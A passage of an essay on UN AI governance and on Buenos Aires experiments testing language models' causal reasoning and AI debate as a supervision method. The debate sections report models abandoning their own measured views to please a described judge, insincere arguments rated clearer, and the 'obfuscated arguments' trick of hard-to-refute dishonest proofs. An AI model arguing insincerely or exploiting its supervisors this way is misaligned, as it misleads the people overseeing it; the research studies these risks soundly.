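- the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
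- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said was absent from the systems of 2024

Until then, the scientific panel could commission research on the question, and governments could compare incidents in the policy dialogue.

The difficulty with this plan is timing, as the members recognize. AI systems are fast and opaque, so a response that begins only once a threat has appeared may come too late. Their example of chemical weapons is discouraging, because 94 years passed between the first Hague Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The panel could help governments notice a danger sooner, but governments would still have to negotiate a treaty, fund an agency and recruit inspectors.

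The UN agency that Martínez had earlier proposed with Ricardo Rodríguez would have had the main task of enforcing a treaty against developing autonomous weapons. The AI office would concentrate on civilian uses and could not enforce anything. The final report gives a further reason to doubt that inspectors could enforce such a treaty. The members expected AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, to be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide.

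Martínez may still have favoured an agency, since members could disagree with individual points. She also worked on military AI outside the UN body, as an adviser to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's profile *Vanina Martínez*.

### Risk and responsibility in the 2024 slides

Few statements by Martínez on the body's work, Latin America or inclusion seem to be on record. In December 2024 she spoke at an online event on AI and the rule of law in Latin America, where one question was how much international bodies listen to the Global South. The announcement, Inter-American Dialogue's *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to the Rule of Law* (2024), includes the question but was published before she answered it.

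The slides *Ética e IA, Ley europea de la IA*, dated 5 July 2024, are a better source for how she presented risk during her term. In them, Martinez and Casanovas (2024), colleagues at IIIA-CSIC, describe AI systems as software that humans conceive, design, program, build, deploy and use, and say that AI gives technology a capacity for autonomy and decision-making. Together, these statements mean that a system can act without step-by-step instructions while people remain answerable for building it or putting it to work.

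They ask whether the user is responsible when a system makes a mistake, whether society should rely on suppliers' goodwill or the state has a role, and whom AI leaves out. Martínez had argued in Argentina against leaving such matters to companies' goodwill, and by 2024 she could point to a law that didn't rely on it.

That law is the European Union's AI Act, which divides duties among everyone in a system's "value chain," from the makers of its components to the organization that uses it. The slides focus on education, where the Act classes several uses as high-risk. If a public school buys software that watches pupils for cheating during exams, the supplier must show that the software meets the Act's requirements, and the makers of its components must give the supplier the information and technical access it needs. The school must assess the software's effects on pupils' rights before using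 it, and update the assessment if circumstances change.

Risk in this example depends mainly on use. The same program would be high-risk if it marked exams but not if it drafted the school newsletter. The Act also has rules for very capable general-purpose models, which the slides mention briefly. The UN body's conditions for an agency instead concern what a system can do and whether anyone can control it. A regulator needs both approaches because an ordinary program can unfairly keep a pupil out of university, and a very capable one may be dangerous before anybody has chosen a use for it.

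Martinez and Casanovas conclude that in Europe the balance between ethics and law has shifted towards law, with penalties for those who break the rules. This shift had not happened in Argentina. A pupil in Rosario whose school bought the same exam software could not rely on the European Act. She might benefit indirectly if the company sold one compliant version everywhere, but, like the 118 countries, she would have had no say in the rules.

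### Criticism from Latin America

The digital rights organization Derechos Digitales (2025) criticized debates on regulation in a report on a workshop about AI, human rights and social justice in Latin America. It said these debates move quickly, follow agendas and timetables that are not always public, and have generally failed to include Latin American countries and civil society adequately. The criticism covered national, regional and global efforts, not the UN body alone.

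The Advisory Body largely agreed about exclusion, and its count of 118 countries quantifies the complaint. It can also point to more than 250 written submissions, discussions with over 500 experts, and public deadlines. But those deadlines were very short, and a small organization with no staff in New York or Geneva would have struggled to influence a first report due within about two months. The consultation figures also don't show how many suggestions from the region changed the text.

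Ariel Vercelli, a CONICET researcher in Mar del Plata, was harsher about the final report in *United Nations, artificial intelligences and regulations*, a short paper for a November 2024 workshop. He calls the diagnosis the report's most accurate and interesting part, but finds the recommendations uncertain and pretentious. He describes the report as a sum of individual positions with no binding force, and thinks it is "disturbing and paradoxical" that the members of an international body spoke only for themselves. He contrasts the report with two resolutions on AI that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024.

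This objection is only partly fair. Resolutions of this kind are not legally binding either, although they show what governments are willing to support in public. Serving in a personal capacity also helps a region with few seats, because members can criticize powerful governments, including their own. The drawback is that no government has to defend the result, so Martínez could agree to a global fund but could not commit Argentina to paying into it.

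Vercelli also argues that the report does more to build a UN "superstructure" on AI than to help people use the technology for development. The members answer that a single small office could support the panel, the dialogue, the standards exchange and the capacity network with lower overheads than separate organizations would have. They can add that the fund and the capacity network are meant to provide practical help.

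But a survey in the Advisory Body's own report gives Vercelli some support. About 70 experts rated 13 obstacles that make it harder for poorer countries to benefit from AI. Weak technological infrastructure ranked first, with an average of 4.46 out of 5, and lack of computing power ranked second. Lack of international governance and standards ranked last, with an average of 3.71. The experts still considered governance important, and the question was about economic and social benefits, not safety or political influence. Even so, the ranking suggests that a poorer country would gain more from the fund and the network than from another forum.

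### What governments carried out

Governments have acted faster on the forums. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and Guterres later proposed 40 experts for it, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reported. The Assembly then appointed them, and they will publish annual reports, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

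The panel's appointment procedure gives the Global South more formal influence than it had over the Advisory Body. Guterres chose the Advisory Body's members himself, whereas the panel's members needed approval from the Assembly, where each of the 118 excluded countries has a vote. Costa Rica and Spain jointly led the negotiations that produced the panel, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El español Román Orús, designado por Naciones Unidas miembro del Panel Científico* (2026). Costa Rica is a Latin American country, but it belongs to the OECD and was not one of the excluded countries.

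The ministry's press release shows how easily the Argentine misunderstanding can recur. In it, the ministry says that the panel's experts act independently of governments, but presents the appointment of the physicist Román Orús as a Spanish success.

The policy dialogue became the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened on 6 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) listed safety, accountability and human oversight among its topics, and governments, companies, academics and civil society among its participants. Guterres said the dialogue had brought all countries to the same table for the first time. The Assembly had planned one meeting in 2026 and one in 2027, although the Advisory Body had wanted two a year.

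Progress on funding has been slower. The Assembly asked for options for voluntary funding of AI capacity, and the United Nations produced a report that took the proposed global fund into account. The report does not itself fund computing time, and voluntary funding would leave the Bolivian team dependent on what donors chose to give each year. The closest thing to the proposed AI office is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which replaced the Secretary-General's technology envoy in 2025 and covers more than AI.

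Whether governments and civil society in the Global South think these bodies have given them a say is not yet clear. Guterres's remark about the table is the organizer's view, and the criticism from Derechos Digitales predates both the panel and the dialogue. In July 2026 the ethics network Globethics (2026) published a position paper based on consultations in Latin America and the Caribbean. It cites *Governing AI for Humanity* alongside texts from UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe. The citation shows that people in the region find the report useful for making their case, but they could also cite it to complain that nobody had listened.

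## Experiments with language models and their use in governance

Martínez proposes that the state test AI systems as it tests medicines, which requires results that officials can interpret. Her recent experimental work with a group centred on the University of Buenos Aires addresses part of this problem. María Victoria Carro is the first author of all three of the group's 2025 papers. Each paper has between seven and twelve authors, so the findings are the team's work. Martínez and Gerardo Simari, her co-author since her doctorate, supervised the two papers that report experiments.

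### Reading a test score

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can and cannot do. Suppose a company offers a health ministry a program that advises doctors, and reports that it scored 90% for medical reasoning. The ministry needs to know a good deal more before it can use that figure. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, sort the details of a test into seven elements:

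- *Evaluation target*: the capability in question and the purpose of the test
- *Task*: the kind of answer required, and how many steps and exchanges it takes
- *Evaluated subject*: the exact system and version, with its settings and tools
- *System inputs*: the source of the questions and the way the prompts present them
- *Evaluation instance*: what counts as a good answer, and who judges it if there is no answer key
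- *Measurement*: the metric, and any baseline for comparison
- *Result analysis*: the statistical checks and the study of errors

Any of these can change what the 90% score means. If the company tested an expensive version that could search the web, the score is weak evidence about the cheaper version it wants to sell. The UN's new Scientific Panel will face the same problem with companies' scores when it reports on what AI can do.

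Carro and her co-authors call the framework "descriptive rather than normative". They take their terms from existing practice so that companies, researchers and officials do not have to learn new vocabulary, and they do not prescribe an order of steps, as some rival schemes do. Their advice comes from earlier literature. For instance, a model should ideally not grade another model of the same family, because models tend to favour their own output.

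This makes the framework easy to adopt but less useful to a regulator. It has no pass mark, so a company could describe all seven elements honestly and still have a poor test. It also leaves out studies of what happens once people use a system. A program that answers exam questions well may still mislead a tired doctor, and the ministry would need separate evidence about that risk.

Even a complete description doesn't establish what a score means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is an inference, because treating it as evidence of a capability assumes a theory of what that capability is. Most evaluations report an average and leave the theory unstated. Suppose programs A and B each get eight out of ten arithmetic problems right. A fails the only two subtraction problems, while B makes two unrelated slips. Their averages are the same, but if arithmetic consists of separate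 skills, A probably can't subtract and B can.

Jo and Wilson add that AI systems often make systematic errors, which depend on things like the wording of a question. In simplified form, a score is ability plus the effect of wording plus random error. Asking more questions averages out the random error, but not a wording effect that pushes every answer the same way.

They direct this objection at AI evaluations in general, but it applies to the framework too. A tester can fill in the capability with only a label, such as "medical reasoning". Carro and colleagues do warn against confusing the quality under test with the metric used to represent it. Jo and Wilson go further and propose an "Evaluation Card" on which testers document and justify their assumptions. Since they don't consider any one theory correct for every test, the ministry would still have to decide which theory suits the program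 it is buying.

### A treatment that makes no difference

The team's study of causal reasoning shows how much can depend on these choices. It uses *contingency*, a measure of how much more often an outcome occurs with a possible cause than without it:

contingency = P(recovery given treatment) − P(recovery given no treatment)

Suppose 30 of 40 treated patients recover, and 15 of 20 untreated patients also recover. The contingency is 30/40 − 15/20 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Twice as many treated patients recovered, but only because twice as many people took the treatment. If 10 of the 20 untreated patients had recovered, the contingency would be 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, which would suggest the treatment helped.

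People often believe that one event causes another even when the second is just as likely without the first, an error psychologists call the illusion of causality. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews two decades of the researchers' own experiments on it. When people judge an ineffective treatment, the illusion is stronger if most patients recover or if most take the treatment, because in either case more patients happen to do both.

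Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three language models 1,000 medical scenarios in which recovery was equally likely with or without the treatment (zero contingency). Each scenario listed between 20 and 100 patients, and stated whether each had taken the treatment and whether each had recovered. The models rated the treatment from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), and the team counted only 0 as correct.

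| Model | Mean rating | Ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.74 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.54 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.07 | 20.5% |

The seven elements describe the study like this:

| Element | In the causal study |
|---|---|
| Evaluation target | Recognizing that the records show no link between treatment and recovery |
| Task | One number, in a single reply |
| Evaluated subject | The three models, at several settings for how random their replies are |
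| System inputs | Computer-generated lists of patients, with prompts that forbid explanations |
| Evaluation instance | Only 0 is correct, so nobody has to judge the replies |
| Measurement | Mean, median and share of zeros, with no human baseline |
| Result analysis | Significance tests, and a comparison of invented, unnamed, alternative and established treatments |

The rating scale is a problem because ratings can't fall below 0, so any error raises the average, and because the prompt labels the midpoint "quite effective". Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) conceded in an earlier version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, that the scale might partly explain the result. They also had the same models write headlines for summaries of research that had found only a correlation. When the models were told to act as journalists, between 17.5% and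 35.4% of their headlines implied a cause, compared with 22% in an earlier study of press releases written by people. The models' results were therefore much closer to people's when they wrote headlines than when they gave ratings.

The ban on explanations also prevented a model from writing out the four totals before answering. A wrong answer could therefore come from failing to count a hundred patients or from failing to understand causes, and the results would not distinguish the two.

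The patient records may also have contributed to the high ratings. In the one scenario that Carro and colleagues print in full, 26 of the 32 patients took the medicine, and the list opens with 13 who took it and recovered. Half of the patients recovered both among those who took the medicine and among those who didn't, although the paper's summary gives 80% for both groups. The contingency is zero either way. The paper also reports identical averages and spreads for two randomness settings, which is probably a copying error. A third setting gave similar results, so the ranking of the models doesn't depend on the repeated figures.

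### Do the models only repeat causal language?

Carro and colleagues conclude that their findings support the view that language models reproduce causal language without understanding causality. The models rated invented medicines at least as highly as real ones, so knowledge of real drugs cannot explain the high ratings. But people make the same error. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, by Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), 260 volunteers rated a drug with zero contingency, meaning that patients recovered equally often with it (18 of 24) and without it (18 of 24). Their average rating was about 53 out of 100.

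Most of these volunteers also gave ratings above 0, and their average was higher than those of Claude and Gemini and lower than that of GPT-4o-Mini. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the volunteers saw one patient at a time and used a scale with different labels. Even so, they show that people who understand causes can make this error, so a rating above 0 does not prove that a model is merely repeating causal phrases.

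A high rating may not be an error. If doctors gave the drug only to the sickest patients, equal recovery rates would suggest that it worked. To test whether this kind of reasoning explained the human ratings, Barreiro and her co-authors told half the volunteers that a coin toss had decided who got the drug. This made no difference to the ratings, so the reasoning probably explains little of the human result. Nobody knows whether it explains more of the models' results, since their prompts did not say how doctors had chosen the patients.

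A better test of the team's conclusion would include treatments that work and treatments that do harm. If a model rated all of them at 75, its ratings would not depend on the evidence. Ratings of 95 for a useful drug, 75 for a useless one and 20 for a harmful one would show that the evidence does affect them, with a bias towards finding an effect. The team lists such scenarios as future work.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a roughly similar test on a different task. Models and people rated how strongly pairs of events were connected, such as a colleague's burst of emails and a decision about a promotion, on a scale from 1 to 7. With ambiguous evidence, GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24, against 4.34 for people. Its rating fell to 2.55 when the emails came after the decision and rose to 6.98 when there was direct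 evidence of a connection. The other three models in this comparison followed the same pattern. The models responded to evidence but overrated it when it was weak, which describes the problem better than repetition without comprehension does.

Mai's team also asked people and models to choose between two groups with equal proportions of good and bad behaviour, one of which had twice as many reports. People chose the less documented group 46% of the time, GPT-5 13% and GPT-5.2 12%. Preferring the group with more evidence can be reasonable, but GPT-5.2 usually chose it even when its record was slightly worse. Asking models to reason step by step reduced their errors on most tasks, but on average they still did worse than people. This suggests the ban on explanations accounts for only some of the high ratings in the Buenos Aires study.

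### Debates between models

AI debate is meant for questions that the supervisor cannot easily check, unlike a drug rating, which a doctor can check against the patient records. Two models argue opposite sides, and a judge, human or model, decides between them. The debaters have to persuade the judge, whereas in the argumentation frameworks of Martínez's earlier research, formal rules determine which arguments to accept.

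The debate method rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Most experiments have used questions with known answers and treated a debater as lying if it defends the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, object that lying also requires believing the claim is false. A debater that sincerely holds a mistaken view might defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth.

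They therefore began with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and measured what o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash "believed" about each. They put every question to each model five times and recorded its most common answer. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The team counted a stable answer as a belief, and admits that this measure is fairly weak.

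Before some of the debates, a model read a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own measured belief, and chose a side to defend. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective. Each debater then had three turns. The team reports four findings:

- All four models abandoned their measured belief much more often when they had read about a hostile judge than when they had no description of the judge.
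- When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage in five of the six pairings. Each pairing had 290 debates, so an unbiased judge would give the second speaker about 145 wins, and rarely more than 162.
- All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their measured belief. The team used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. Overall, o3 scored +110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 +12.9, with the other two below zero, and each model's rating was higher for sincere arguments than for insincere ones.
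- Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared sincere and insincere arguments by the same debater without knowing which was which. It rated the insincere ones clearer and more relevant for all four debaters.

The team takes the higher ratings for sincere arguments as support for the premise, but the judge's own views could also explain them. In the debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the judge and all four debaters oppose lying to a patient, the side against lying will win most of the debates because the judge already agrees with it, and every debater will seem more persuasive when sincere.

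Questions on which the debaters disagree would give a fairer test. If a model that opposes lying wins more often when arguing against it than a model that accepts lying does when arguing the same side, sincerity is probably helping.

The quality ratings are evidence against the premise, but they are not conclusive, because they come from a different judge that read isolated arguments rather than whole debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort, which in people often produces longer and more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this applies to AI. An unpopular position may also need more evidence. Whatever the cause, a supervisor who rewards better-written arguments could unintentionally reward insincere ones.

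The experiment can show at most that sincerity persuades, not that truth wins, because the questions have no agreed answers and nobody can refute a moral position with a fact. Theorists already know of cases where the premise fails. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute, such as a proof with a thousand steps and one hidden mistake. The paper proposes new rules of debate to deal with such cases, so the premise may hold under some rules and fail under others.

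### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced all the models used in the 2025 experiments. Nobody seems to have repeated the drug-rating task or the measurement of debaters' beliefs with current models. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people, but on a different causal task.

The closest follow-up on debate comes from the same group, again with Martínez and Simari as advisers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and recruited 507 people across five experiments. The questions had correct answers and concerned little-known science and technology. Both debaters wrote at the same time so that neither had the advantage of going second. The team assigned the sides, so the study does not test whether debaters do better when they argue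 sincerely.

Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who instead questioned a single model arguing for one answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's low starting accuracy may explain some of its gain. With two possible answers, accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only made people guess.

Debate had mixed effects on model judges. When the team did not give them a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that replaced human judges with a cheap model could make its supervision worse by adding a debate.

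The team also instructed some model judges to hold a false belief about a debate's topic, then had panels of three judges discuss the debate before a final answer. When all three were copies of one model, a lone judge with the right belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to it 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues say this could challenge the premise about lying. But by the definition in their 2025 paper, the mistaken judges were not lying, because they were defending the belief they had been given, and panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. The result is better evidence against using several copies of one model as a jury than against the premise.

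Human judges were more reliable when they were confident. Of those who read a debate on a question before answering it, 61.3% chose correctly. Accuracy rose to 75% when judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. An agency that relied on debate would need another way to decide the less confident cases.
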